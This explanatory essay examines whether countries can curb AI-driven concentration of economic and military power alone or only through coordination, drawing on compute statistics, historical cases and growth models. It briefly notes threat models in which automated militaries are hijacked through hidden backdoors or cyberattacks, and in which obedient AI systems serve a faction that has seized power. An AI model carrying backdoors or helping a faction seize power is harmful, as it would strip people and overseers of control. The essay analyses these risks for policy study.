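# International coordination against AI-driven concentration of economic and military power

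## What is being concentrated, and in whose hands

Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) may let a few states, companies or rulers gather more economic and military power than anyone has held before. A country could try to prevent this by changing who owns, controls or benefits from AI, through measures ranging from a tax to a new political order, or by developing and using less AI than it is able to. Either course might weaken it relative to rivals that did neither. One proposed answer is international coordination, in which several powers take such steps at the same time, each on condition that the others do the same. Some critics expect a single country to manage well enough alone, or doubt that AI will give any state dominance, while others fear that a global regime strong enough to enforce the agreement would itself concentrate power.

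Power today is unequal but far from a monopoly. According to *Extreme power concentration*, a profile by the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, no country earns more than a quarter of the world's income and no company earns as much as 1%. More than two billion people live in electoral democracies, although almost six billion live in countries without free and fair elections.

### How chips become power

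A modern AI model is a very large file of numbers, called weights. Developers train it by running enormous quantities of text and other data through specialised chips and adjusting the weights until the model performs well. Running the finished model also takes chips. The chips sit in data centres, which need a great deal of electricity. A fairly small number of researchers know how to make the whole process work for the most advanced models.

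These inputs differ in how easily they move. Anyone who downloads or steals a set of weights can copy them at almost no cost. Chips are hard to make, and Stanford HAI (2026), which publishes the annual AI Index, reports that a single Taiwanese company, TSMC, fabricates almost every leading AI chip. The institute estimates that the world's stock is equivalent to 17.1 million H100s, the Nvidia chip used as the common unit, and has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Data centres take money and time to build. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) expected America's biggest technology companies to spend some $670 billion on them in 2026, about 2% of US GDP, and said that grid capacity, permitting rules and political opposition were increasingly limiting construction.

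Training is also a fixed cost that does not depend on how many users a country has, whereas the cost of running a model grows with use. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) makes this point and projects that by 2028 the leading training run will cost $6.6 billion and the leading cluster of chips $20.6 billion, amounts few countries could keep spending year after year.

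A trained model produces economic output when someone runs copies of it to do work that people would pay for, such as writing software or designing parts. The number of copies depends on the chips available, so computing power ("compute") behaves more and more like a labour force. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) describes two uses of compute. It supplies AI researchers and parallel experiments, which speed up work on the next model, and it supplies AI workers to the economy and, if needed, the military. If two countries had equally good models that needed the same amount of compute to run, the ratio of their AI workforces would equal the ratio of the compute they used to run them. Physical work also needs robots, so factories still matter.

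Military capability also comes from copies of a model, which can sift intelligence, plan operations, look for security flaws in enemy software or steer vehicles. Segal's *The AI Balance of Power* notes that US forces have already used Claude, a model from the American company Anthropic, to support operations in Iran. It is much harder to say whether such uses could add up to a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to impose one's will on all rivals and to keep that position.

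### Between countries and within them

Power can become concentrated between countries, within a country, or both. In the first case, one state or bloc holds a growing share of the world's economic or military power; in the second, a small group of rulers, owners or officials holds a growing share of their own country's power.

The United States of the late 1940s held a large share of the world's power, which was spread fairly widely at home. It made roughly half of the world's manufactured goods and had the only atomic bombs until 1949, yet incomes had become more equal, trade unions were strong and control of Congress changed hands at elections. Black citizens in the South, most of whom could not vote, benefited much less from this. In Myanmar in 2021, by contrast, generals deposed an elected government and took the state's power for themselves, while the country's power in the world did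 not grow.

A country's effort to keep up with foreign rivals in AI could concentrate power at home. 80,000 Hours describes a fictional scenario in which the US government, afraid that China will overtake it, puts all American AI development under one secret council of officials and company executives. By 2035, the US economy has tripled while other nations have stagnated, and the executives of two companies steer nearly every important decision through the AI systems that advise the council.

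### Why rulers have needed other people

Large undertakings have always needed the cooperation of many people. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 at its peak, and Amazon employs about 1.5 million. Workers who are hard to replace can strike, quit or emigrate. A state that depends on taxes from their earnings has a selfish reason to keep them healthy, educated and reasonably content, even without elections.

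Governments' need for soldiers has given people similar bargaining power. Many of the soldiers in Britain's mass army in the First World War had no vote. In 1918 Parliament extended the vote to nearly all men over 21 and to those aged 19 or over who had served in the war. The United States lowered its voting age to 18 in 1971, during the Vietnam War, after campaigners had argued that anyone old enough to fight was old enough to vote. Soldiers can also refuse orders. In Petrograd in 1917 much of the garrison joined the crowds it was supposed to disperse, and the tsar fell within days. This power is unreliable, however, and many conscript armies have served dictators.

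Automation could weaken both kinds of leverage. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that if wages shrink as a share of income and governments do not redistribute, most income will go to the owners of capital and land, and others will find it hard to regain influence through work. 80,000 Hours adds that a government that got most of its revenue from AI companies would lose its economic reason to serve its citizens. Elections might continue, but if change were fast enough, a vote every few years could come too late to affect much. An automated military force that obeyed one commander would have no soldiers who could refuse orders.

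The timing is very uncertain. In one survey that 80,000 Hours cites, AI researchers gave even odds that AI could do all human tasks by 2047, but when asked a similar question about automating all human occupations, they gave even odds only by 2116. People who lose their economic leverage also do not necessarily lose their rights. Pensioners mostly neither work nor fight, yet politicians in many democracies court them more than any other group. Norway's government has drawn a large income from oil for decades and the country has remained a democracy, but it was one before the oil arrived. In the Gulf monarchies, where rulers had oil money before any democracy developed, citizens got generous benefits but little political say. Existing institutions seem to matter a lot, which is a reason to care about their condition before automation goes far.

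### Who holds what in late 2026

Since 2022, about 72% of AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself, leaving about 18% for everyone else. These estimates come from *Geopolitics of AI*, a digest by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks chips through customs records. The American share appears to be rising. 何 (2026), *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, a Taiwanese news report on Epoch AI's analysis, puts it at 78% for compute acquired in the first half of 2026. China has a larger share of the world's AI chips by number, about 18%, but it relies heavily on weaker ones.

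Many policy papers use an older split of compute from May 2025, with 75% for the United States and 15% for China. The newer estimates probably deserve more weight. Abecassis and colleagues count 1,079,000 H100-equivalents in the United States, 231,000 in China and 79,000 in the rest of the G7 as of October 2025. These add up to less than a tenth of Stanford HAI's world total, so such counts must miss most of the world's chips. Smuggling makes China's share hard to estimate by any method. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of all the compute there, but its range runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Ratios of American to Chinese compute range from about seven to one in Dan Wang's *America and China* (Freedom Frequency) to nine to one in Parrack's essay.

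China will struggle to close this gap with its own chips. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, a leading Chinese chip designer, will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps around 1% by 2028 if it cannot buy foreign memory. American export controls and smaller budgets both constrain Chinese companies. Alibaba, for example, plans to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone, according to Brookings.

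Chinese models are closer to the American frontier than the gap in chips would suggest. Every model at the frontier of Epoch AI's capability index since 2023 has come from the United States, and Chinese models have trailed by four to 14 months, with an average of seven. Wang, writing in November 2026, puts the lag at six to nine months. Test scores can make the gap look trivial. Caixin Global (2026) reported a Stanford finding that the best American and Chinese models were only 2.7% apart, but a few points on a test may represent half a year of work. In July 2026 the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI announced Kimi-K3, an open-weight model, which means others can download its weights. According to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026), one day into testing it ranked third on an independent index, behind one model from Anthropic and one from OpenAI. Such rankings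 mostly cover publicly released models, and companies also use some models that they don't release, so the true gap could be wider.

Other countries hold pieces of the supply chain, some of them hard to replace. Taiwan has TSMC, the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits, and South Korean firms make much of the fast memory that AI chips need. The Gulf states have energy and capital. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) divides the chain into 137 positions and distinguishes those held by a country's companies from those located in the country. Swiss companies hold nine positions, while Switzerland hosts one. Vietnamese companies hold one, while Vietnam hosts four. Liu and Turobov caution that neither kind of link proves government control.

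AI talent is more widely spread than chips. Segal writes that China trains close to half of the world's top-tier AI researchers, while the United States attracts the best of them. Abecassis and colleagues report that 87 of the 100 most-cited researchers come from or work in countries other than those two. They think that middle-sized powers could build frontier models if they pooled their talent and computing power, but that one acting alone must either depend on foreign systems, which the supplier can degrade or cut off, or be weaker without them.

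The American share is concentrated in a few companies. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Private investment in American AI exceeded $109 billion in 2024, while the US government spent about $3.3 billion on non-defence AI research in fiscal year 2025. Segal sees no settled balance of power between these firms and the state, but he has little doubt that the Communist Party is in command in China. A large national share of compute may therefore strengthen a government, a few companies or both.

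### Four mechanisms, and a sceptical reply

MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI that can do the work of human researchers to compress a century of technological progress into less than a decade. They list four ways in which power could then become concentrated:

- Loyal automated militaries and bureaucracies. Even a dictator now depends on supporters who can desert, and obedient machines could replace them.
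- Military power-grabs. Someone could take over an automated force through a hidden backdoor, an insider's instructions or a cyberattack. A company at the frontier might even build a force of its own.
- Economic concentration. Income moves from workers to owners, and differences in growth widen until one country outgrows the rest.
- First-mover advantages. Whoever leads for a while uses the time to secure scarce minerals, sites for power generation, patents or territory in space, and to shape regulation before others catch up.

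Loyal machines concentrate power mainly within a country, as do power-grabs unless the hijacker is a foreign state. The economic mechanism works both within and between countries, while early seizure of resources matters most between them. MacAskill and Moorhouse's precedent for early seizure is Russia, which enlarged its territory about fifty-fold between the mid-1500s and 1900, partly thanks to better weapons, and still draws strength from the land long after losing its technical edge. They attach no probabilities to the four mechanisms, and the danger depends heavily on the speed of progress they expect, because a seven-month lead is worth far more if those months bring years of ordinary progress.

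The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that AI will have its effects so quickly. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) compares it to electricity and the internet, general technologies that changed a great deal but took decades to do so. After a method is invented, companies must turn it into products, and then people and organisations must change how they work, which is usually the slowest part. Electric motors, for example, did little for factory output until owners had redesigned their buildings and routines around them. If AI spreads like this, rivals will have matched today's best models long before anyone has finished putting them to use, so a short lead in invention will give little power.

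There is good evidence for part of this. Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have lagged the best closed ones by only four months on average, so knowledge of how to build strong models does spread. 80,000 Hours is worried about concentration but accepts that the number of frontier companies might grow, or that any feedback loop of AI improving AI might fizzle out and let laggards catch up. But a country that downloads a model still needs chips to run it, and chips are spreading much more slowly. Abecassis and colleagues also expect security agencies to press for an end to open releases once the models become dangerous enough.

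The sceptical argument is most convincing for hospitals, schools and small firms, which change slowly whatever the technology. Armies at war and AI companies that use their own models for research can adopt a tool much faster. US forces were using Claude in Iran even as the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk after a dispute with the company over surveillance and autonomous weapons.

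## The argument that reform in one country fails

A country that wanted to spread the gains from AI more widely, or to develop it more slowly, would have to do so while armies and companies elsewhere went on adopting it. Many people conclude that no country can afford to go first. They have in mind both reform of who owns, controls or benefits from AI and the means of force, and restraint in developing or using AI. Laid out in full, the argument has five premises:

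1. The reform slows or shrinks the country's AI capability.
2. At least one rival does not follow.
3. The gap turns into economic or military superiority before the reformer can respond.
4. That superiority lets the rival overturn the reform or hollow it out.
5. No shield, such as nuclear weapons, allies or trade leverage, prevents this.

The conclusion follows only if all five premises are true. If each has an 80% chance of being true given that the earlier ones are, the chance that all five are true is 0.8 to the fifth power, or about 33%. Doubt about one premise therefore weakens the argument a lot, but a one-in-three chance of losing their independence would still deter most governments from reforming alone.

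The risk of reforming alone depends largely on whether a country can respond in time if a rival pulls ahead. A parliament can repeal a tax within weeks, but a country whose chip factories have closed needs years to rebuild them. Reforms that are easy to reverse are therefore safer to try alone, although domestic opponents can also undo them more easily.

### What counts as failure

People who say that a lone reform would "fail" may mean any of three things. A foreign power could overthrow it by force or threats. The government could abandon it piece by piece under competitive pressure, to keep investment or pay for weapons. Or the reform could survive at home but become irrelevant, because other countries decide which weapons exist, how safe the most powerful AI systems are and who gets the resources those systems open up.

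These outcomes depend on different conditions. To overthrow a reform, a rival must have superior force and be willing to use it. Nuclear weapons might well deter that, but they don't protect against cheaper goods. Erosion requires only a rival that offers investors a better return, even if that rival isn't hostile. Irrelevance requires the least, since the rival can ignore the reformer completely.

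### Which reforms cost capability

A pause in training more powerful models lowers future capability almost by definition, but how much depends on the length of the pause. Chinese models are about seven months behind American ones on average, so a three-month American pause would leave a lead of about four months if Chinese developers kept up their usual pace. Companies could keep running their existing models, so the AI workforce available to the economy need not shrink. But an indefinite pause by one country would eventually give the lead to whoever kept training.

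A heavy tax on capital could be costly or nearly harmless, depending on its design. Suppose a company can spend $100 million on a data centre that will return $110 million in today's money. If the government takes half of the $110 million and allows no deduction for the cost, the company loses $45 million and won't build. If the company can immediately deduct the whole cost from its taxable profits, its own outlay falls to $50 million and its return to $55 million, so the data centre is still worth building. The deduction works only if the company has other profits to set it against, or gets a refund. Even then, the company might move abroad, where it could keep the whole $10 million gain instead of $5 million.

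A government can take AI companies into public ownership without changing the chips they use. Taiwan's government provided almost half of the founding capital of TSMC, now the dominant maker of AI chips. A state that bought AI companies could gain capability by pooling computing power that competitors now hold separately, but it could lose capability if researchers resigned or ministers chose projects for political reasons. Public ownership would also give officials more power, which makes it a poor remedy for concentration within a country unless somebody can control those officials.

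A dividend paid to citizens reduces a country's AI capability only through the way the government funds it. Since 1982, Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from a fund built on oil revenue, and it still has an oil industry. A dividend funded by a badly designed tax on data centres would do the same damage as the tax. A government in a close race might also prefer to spend the money on chips.

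The argument applies to a long pause and to some taxes, but it is not a general reason to reject public ownership or a dividend. Anyone who uses it against a particular reform has to show how much that reform would reduce the country's capability.

### From Engels to Trotsky

The argument is much older than AI. In 1847 Friedrich Engels drafted a programme for the Communist League, in question-and-answer form, which said that the revolution could not take place in one country alone. He reasoned that the world market had made every people dependent on what happened to the others, and that industry had brought the advanced countries to a similar stage, with the same struggle between owners and workers. He therefore expected the revolution to come in England, America, France and Germany at about the same time, and to proceed fastest in England and slowest in Germany. Engels meant this more as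 a forecast than a warning, and he did not argue here that foreign powers would crush a country that went first.

The programme also listed the measures that a revolution would take, including progressive taxes, heavy inheritance taxes, a national bank and publicly funded schooling for all children. Capitalist countries later adopted milder versions of all of these, one country at a time and mostly without a revolution, so interdependence evidently did not prevent a good deal of reform.

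A revolution succeeded in 1917 in Russia, which was not on Engels's list. Deutscher (1967) recounts in *The Unfinished Revolution* that the Bolsheviks regarded their victory as the prelude to a wider upheaval in Europe. But communist risings in Germany failed, and Romanian troops helped bring down a communist government in Hungary after 133 days. By the mid-1920s the Soviet party had to decide whether it could build socialism alone.

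Joseph Stalin answered in *Concerning Questions of Leninism* (1926) that the Soviet Union could build a complete socialist society with its own forces, but could not have a full guarantee against foreign intervention until revolutions had succeeded in at least several other countries. In *Reply to the Discussion*, a speech he gave in November 1926, he went through Engels's measures and told the party that it had already carried out nine-tenths of them. He said Engels's formula had been right for the 1840s, but that capitalism had since changed.

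Leon Trotsky replied in 1928 that Stalin and his ally Nikolai Bukharin feared invasion when cheaper foreign goods were perhaps the greater immediate threat. He wrote that "a Ford tractor is just as dangerous as a Creusot gun" (Creusot was a French arms maker). The tractor exerted constant pressure, while a gun fired only now and then. The state's monopoly of foreign trade reduced this pressure but did not remove it, and Soviet planners had to start from the imports the country could afford. Trotsky's argument rested on a general theory of history, stated in *The New Economic Policy of Soviet Russia*, that a society with higher labour productivity replaces one with lower productivity.

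The quarrel was also a struggle for power after Lenin's death, and neither side's theory can be separated from that struggle. Trotsky pointed out that Stalin had written in 1924 that one country's efforts were not enough to organise socialist production, then reversed the passage in later editions. But the disagreement applies well to AI. Stalin treated failure as overthrow from outside, while Trotsky was describing erosion. If AI lets one country produce most goods and services far more cheaply than another, the second country faces the equivalent of Trotsky's tractor in nearly every industry at once.

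Trotsky also recalled an earlier socialist, Georg von Vollmar, who thought in 1878 that a socialist Germany could survive on its own among capitalist countries. Vollmar expected it to have better technology and lower costs, and so to undersell them. This contradicts the premise that reform makes a country less capable. Vollmar was too optimistic about socialist economies, but his logic is sound, since competition with other countries would not undo a reform that made a country more productive.

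### How rivalry shapes states

Historians and political scientists have asked more broadly how much freedom any state has to choose its internal order while others threaten it. In a 1902 essay later translated into Spanish as *La configuración de los estados y el desarrollo constitucional*, the German historian Otto Hintze objected to explaining constitutions by class struggle alone. He argued that a state's external situation also has a decisive influence on them. Rome's citizen militia and yearly change of commanders suited a city but not the permanent occupation of Spain, so Rome turned to standing armies and long commands, which prepared the way for emperors. On this account, the republic ended through the combined effect of solutions to successive military problems, without anyone in Rome choosing to give it up for security.

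The political scientist Peter Gourevitch brought such arguments together in *The second image reversed* (1978). The title refers to Kenneth Waltz's classification of theories of war, in which the "second image" explains a state's foreign conduct by its domestic structure. Gourevitch instead asked how war and trade shape domestic structure. The standard contrast, which Hintze had also drawn, is between England and Prussia. The Channel protected England, so it needed a navy more than a large army, and a king cannot easily use ships to repress people inland. Prussia lay on an open plain. In the 17th century its ruler persuaded the estates, the assemblies that represented the nobles and towns, to create a standing army that he controlled and financed without their supervision.

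If Hintze and Gourevitch are right, reform most often fails by erosion. Leaders facing a stronger rival give the army, the police or the most productive companies what they ask for, and the constitution gradually loses its force. A country that tried to spread power at home might end up concentrating it in its security establishment.

Gourevitch's own evidence also shows how much room states have to choose their own policies. World prices fell steeply between 1873 and 1896, and cheap foreign grain threatened landowners across Europe. In Britain the imports weakened the aristocracy and sped up democratisation. France and Germany put up high tariffs, which strengthened the republic in France and Bismarck's empire in Germany. Several of the writers Gourevitch reviews conclude that governments keep some choice, particularly in large states, and that a dominant power has more than others. By that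 reasoning the United States, with most of the world's AI chips, could act alone more safely than almost any other country.

Hintze also wrote that free constitutions had appeared only where several states recognised one another as independent equals, while all the great universal empires had been despotic. The evidence is thin, since he had only one large example of a system of equal states, in Europe. But it is a reason to doubt that ending competition between states would make people freer.

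### Poland, France and the Soviet Union

Poland is the clearest case of overthrow from outside. Its neighbours had built centralised monarchies with large armies, and Poland had not. In May 1791 it adopted a constitution that was meant to strengthen the state and that abolished the right of any single deputy to block legislation. Russia invaded a year later, and by 1795 Russia, Prussia and Austria had divided the whole country among themselves. Poland was already weaker than its neighbours when it adopted the reform, and the reform gave them a reason to act before it could catch up.

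Revolutionary France was much stronger. It declared war on Austria in April 1792, so it was not simply the victim of foreign monarchs. By the summer, Prussian and Austrian forces were invading, and their commander had threatened to destroy Paris. In August a crowd stormed the royal palace and the monarchy fell. The new republic drafted young unmarried men in 1793 and had about 750,000 soldiers a year later. Its opponents could not easily match this, because a king who armed his whole population might face a revolt. In this case reform made the country more powerful, whereas the argument assumes that reform weakens it.

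The war still changed the revolution. In 1793 the republic adopted a constitution that gave nearly all men the vote, then suspended it until peace came, and it never took effect. Revolutionary courts sentenced about 17,000 people to death during the Terror. Civil war and rivalry among politicians had much to do with this, so foreign pressure was not the only cause. Napoleon, a successful general, seized power in 1799.

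The coalition entered Paris in 1814 and restored the monarchy, but it left much of the revolution's social reform in place. The new king kept equality before the law and let buyers keep the land that the revolution had confiscated. Prussia had already copied some of the French reforms. After Napoleon defeated it in 1806, it began to abolish serfdom and then built a mass army.

The Soviet Union survived longer but sacrificed more to do so. British, French, American and Japanese troops intervened in its civil war, and the Red Army grew to about five million men. Single appointed managers replaced the factory committees that workers had set up in 1917, partly because the government was desperate to supply the front. Stalin later quoted Lenin's warning that the country lived in a system of states and had to prove itself by military organisation as well. In 1931 he told industrial managers that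 the Soviet Union was fifty to a hundred years behind the advanced countries and had ten years to catch up. Germany invaded ten years later and lost, partly because of the industry the Soviet Union had built in that decade.

Building it so fast led to a famine that killed millions. Militarisation also outlasted the emergency. In the 1980s American intelligence put Soviet military spending at around 15% of national output, more than twice the American share. No foreign army overthrew the Soviet state, but its failure to match Western productivity helped to cause its breakup in 1991, as Trotsky might have expected.

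Foreign threats do not fully explain the Soviet dictatorship. The Bolsheviks founded their secret police in December 1917, before any Western troops had landed, and rulers have an interest in exaggerating outside danger. The Soviet case supports the claim that competition can militarise a reforming state, but it is not evidence of how a government that accepted elections and a free press would have responded to the same pressure.

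### States that stayed different

Other countries have kept unusual social orders among stronger or less scrupulous rivals. Sweden collects about 40% of GDP in taxes, compared with roughly a quarter in the United States, and has kept its welfare state while remaining rich, open to trade and at peace. But it abolished two of the taxes that fell most directly on capital, the inheritance tax in 2004 and the wealth tax in 2007.

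Costa Rica abolished its army after a civil war in 1948 and is still a democracy. Its disarmament worked because other countries were prepared to defend it. When rebels crossed the border from Nicaragua in 1955, the Organization of American States took Costa Rica's side and the United States sold it fighter planes for a dollar each.

Britain is an example of a powerful country that acted before others at some economic cost. It banned its slave trade in 1807 and began to free the slaves in most of its empire in 1834, while Cuba and Brazil kept slavery until the 1880s and took a growing share of the sugar market. Britain still remained the leading naval and industrial power. It used its navy to stop slave ships and paid Spain and Portugal to accept limits on the trade. Acting alone became a way to get others to follow, a possibility the five premises leave out if read as a fixed sequence.

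Japan shows the limits of such examples. From the 1630s its rulers tightly controlled foreign trade and contact, and they preserved their social order for more than two centuries. Distance protected them, and no outside power wanted to pay for a conquest. American steam warships arrived in 1853 and forced the country to open its ports, and the regime collapsed within 15 years. Its successor introduced conscription and built modern industry as fast as it could. A regime can look secure for a long time and still fall quickly once its rivals' technology is far enough ahead.

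Any list of survivors is also biased because it leaves out conquered states such as Poland. The historical cases suggest that reform in one country often survives when it strengthens the country, when the gap with rivals is modest, or when the country has allies or is far from its rivals. They offer little evidence about what would happen if AI opened a much wider gap within a few years.

### "Others will do it anyway"

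Politicians and companies already use a loose version of this argument to oppose ordinary regulation. They say that if the United States regulates its developers, China will build the same systems without the rules, so the rules bring danger and no benefit. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state-level AI regulation after supporters warned that the country would otherwise lose the race to China, but the ban did not become law.

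In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), the legal scholar Gilad Abiri calls this idea of winning first and fixing problems later the "Regulation Sacrifice". He identifies and rejects three assumptions behind it: that a lead gained by dropping safeguards will last, that safeguards slow development enough to matter, and that being first brings more security than hasty deployment takes away.

Abiri points out that the best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one on a popular ranking fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. Such scores understate how far Chinese models lag, and the American advantage in chips has lasted. Still, if knowledge of how to build models spreads quickly, a country that slows down can also catch up quickly. Abiri's evidence therefore supports the case for reforming alone as well as the case for regulation, provided the reforming country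 keeps enough chips to use what it learns.

The evidence that rules need not slow companies down comes mostly from other industries. Firms that tested products under the supervision of Britain's financial regulator received authorisation 40% faster than usual, and those that completed testing attracted 6.6 times as much investment as their peers, though firms that chose to enter the programme may already have been better prepared. The US Food and Drug Administration cut its median review time for new drugs from 26.6 months to 9.9 after Congress let it charge companies fees. This is good evidence that a well-funded regulator works faster than a poorly funded one, but not that companies move faster with a regulator than without one. Abiri concedes that bad rules can be expensive, and cites an estimate that the Dodd-Frank Act, America's banking reform after the 2008 financial crisis, raised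 banks' costs by more than $50 billion a year.

Rivals are more restrained than the slogan implies. China has had binding rules for generative AI since 2023, and Baidu, a Chinese search company, had to hold back its chatbot for about six months while regulators assessed it. But Chinese leaders also speak of AI as a contest between great powers, and the regulator dropped a proposed licensing requirement from the final rules. Abiri believes similar fears influence policy in Beijing, but notes that the evidence there is more circumstantial. Each government can then cite the other's leniency to justify its own.

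Governments may have another motive for accepting the slogan. Reis (2025) argues in *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action* that states often gain more from relying on powerful companies than from constraining them, because the companies add to national power abroad. The paper's example is the internet, which the United States preferred to leave in private hands and use for surveillance. A government in that position has reason to exaggerate the drawbacks of regulation.

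Even where the slogan is true, it does not settle what a country should do. A rule that stops a domestic company from selling a dangerous product protects the people who would have bought it, whatever a foreign company does. When a system's harm would cross borders, a rival's refusal makes acting alone less useful, but it also gives both sides a reason to offer restraint on condition that the other accepts it too. Abiri finds that the fear of falling behind also gets in the way of such agreements, because each government worries that a binding limit would hold it back more than its rival.

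## Capital flight and unequal economic growth

Rivals can erode a country's reform, or make it irrelevant, through ordinary economic competition. Investment may move to countries that tax or regulate it less, which is called capital flight. Unequal growth may also make a rival's economy so large that the reforming country's choices hardly matter to anyone else. The danger from either process depends mostly on how fast an automated economy would grow.

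### Why automation makes capital more mobile

In 2013, Thomas Piketty argued that inequality tends to grow indefinitely because the rich save more than the poor and earn higher returns. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel say they think he was wrong about the past. A worker who already has enough hammers gains little from another, so as the rich accumulated capital (tools, buildings and other productive property), each extra unit earned less and wages rose. Capital's share of income in rich countries has stayed between 20% and 40%.

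Full automation would remove this correction. Trammell and Patel use the term for a world where capital is abundant and machines can produce every good and service, or a close substitute. Owners could then keep adding machines without running short of people to operate them. They conclude that a steeply progressive tax on capital would be essentially the only way to prevent extreme inequality, but that a country would find it hard to levy one alone.

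Governments already tax income from capital more lightly than wages, probably because capital moves more easily than workers do. Trammell and Patel expect automation to widen this difference for three reasons. First, owners usually move capital by letting a factory wear out and investing abroad instead of replacing it, which takes less time when the economy is growing fast and equipment soon becomes obsolete. They cite an estimate that graphics processors, the chips most used for AI, lose 30% of their value a year, compared with an old rule of thumb of 5–10% for capital in general. Second, investors now have to build where they can find skilled workers, but robot factories could go almost anywhere. Third, new technology may let people run productive equipment in international waters or in space, outside any country's jurisdiction.

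Trammell and Patel illustrate the importance of speed with an investor who holds equal amounts of capital in two countries. When one country raises its tax, the investor starts putting all new money into the other. Call the initial amount in each country 1 and the yearly return r. Total capital after t years is 2(1+r)^t. The taxed stock stays at 1, so the other country holds 2(1+r)^t − 1, which is twice the taxed stock when (1+r)^t = 1.5. That takes about 8.3 years at a return of 5%, but only seven months at 100%. Depreciation makes the gap grow faster. If the taxed machines lost 30% of their value each year and the investor replaced none of them in that country, the ratio would reach two to one after a single year, even with a net return of 5%.

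The example assumes that a higher tax drives away all new investment, which does not happen today. When some investors leave a country, the remaining machines become scarcer relative to its workers and earn more, until the higher return makes up for the tax. Germany, for example, still has factories despite Ireland's lower corporate tax. But this adjustment works only while workers are scarce. After full automation, the return on a machine might barely depend on how many others were in the same country, and investors would then have little reason to stay in a higher-tax country other than cheap energy, good courts and physical safety.

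A government can also repeal a tax within seven months, so capital flight is more likely to weaken the reform than to ruin the country.

Governments have sometimes forced tax havens to cooperate. In 2010 the US Congress threatened a 30% tax on payments from the United States to foreign banks that hid American customers, and Switzerland gave up much of its banking secrecy. The threat carried little risk for the United States because havens have few people and therefore small economies. Trammell and Patel point out that population would no longer limit the size of an automated economy. A haven that attracted enough capital might outgrow the countries trying to sanction it, and could eventually threaten them.

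### How one economy could outgrow the rest

Tom Davidson examines this possibility in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. He is interested in economic growth as a route to a decisive strategic advantage because a country could gain one this way without attacking anyone or breaking any international norm.

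Two economies that grow at the same steady rate keep the same relative size. American output is about eight times British output, and it would stay that way. Davidson argues that this could change once machines can do both mental and physical work, because a country could then spend its output on making more workers. Those workers would produce more output, and the growth rate itself would rise. He describes such growth with the equation

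Y(t) = Y0 / (1 − kY0t)

where Y0 is a country's initial output, t is time and k determines how strongly output feeds back into growth. At any moment the economy grows at a rate of k times its current output, so a bigger economy grows faster. Suppose that one country starts with an output of 2 and another with 1, that k is 0.01 and that t is in years:

| Year | Larger economy | Smaller economy | Ratio |
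|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 25 | 4 | 1.33 | 3 |
| 40 | 10 | 1.67 | 6 |
| 49 | 100 | 1.96 | 51 |

The larger economy grows at 2% a year at first and at 100% a year by year 49. The smaller one almost doubles its output over the same period, so its people are better off, but its share of combined output falls from a third to less than 2%. In year 50 the equation gives the larger country infinite output, so the equation can hold only until energy, materials or something else runs short.

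The same equation gives a rough idea of how much a reform might reduce a country's output. Suppose two economies both start at 1, with k at 0.02 in one, while a tax lowers k by a tenth, to 0.018, in the other. After 49 years the untaxed economy is 5.9 times as large. With ordinary growth of 2% and 1.8% a year, it would be only 10% larger. But the taxed economy reaches the same output about five years later, so the danger of the tax lies in what a rival could do in the meantime.

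For one country to produce nearly everything, output would have to double every couple of years. Davidson notes that most economists do not expect AI to speed up growth that much. He thinks doubling times of weeks may eventually be possible, but he considers his conclusions tentative.

### Trade, copying and other objections

The equation assumes each country grows only from its own resources. But countries trade, and close trading partners grow more like a single economy. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output, so if everyone got the new technology at once, the countries producing the other three quarters could form a bloc and outgrow it. Davidson concludes that a country or bloc needs more than half of world output to leave the rest behind.

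He thinks the United States might pass that threshold through its lead in AI. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution. If American output grew eightfold relative to the rest of the world's, the American share would rise from 25% to about 70%. The precedent is weak, because Britain started from a tiny share and even at its peak produced only around a tenth of the world's output. But the United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

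A second objection is that no country makes everything it needs. The United States would have to rediscover much of what the Dutch company ASML knows before it could print advanced chips alone. Davidson imagines a sudden end to trade that cuts every country's output to a third. The leader's share of world output would be unchanged, and if its output then doubled every year, it would recover in about 19 months. This scenario assumes that all countries lose equally, but one that controlled a scarce machine or material might lose much less than its customers, which would give it bargaining power. The leader could also separate from its partners gradually, or threaten to separate to get better terms.

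Davidson takes technological diffusion, the spread of a technology by trade, copying, hiring or theft, more seriously. Others can copy what the leader has to invent, as Japan and China did when they grew faster than the United States in the 20th century. He argues that copying is hard to prevent. OpenAI's announcement of o1, which included a graph of how performance improved as the model computed for longer, helped others reproduce the method. Competitors can also train their own models on the output of any model that a company sells access to, or buy a robot and take it apart.

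He also expects American companies to spread the technology deliberately. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, so AI companies would earn the most by selling their services to manufacturers abroad, such as those in Germany. AI systems would show German workers how to build robots in German factories, and those robots would build the next generation there. To prevent this, the US government would have to block sales that made the US richer, to get a larger share of a smaller world economy.

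Davidson can imagine two groups making that effort. The first is a small faction that has seized power in the United States and uses obedient AI systems to run the government and much of the economy. Concentration of power within one country would then make concentration between countries more likely. The second is an American-led bloc that wants to outgrow authoritarian states and extends its existing export controls on chips. The controls would probably have to work mainly through hardware, because chips spread more slowly than knowledge of how to build models.

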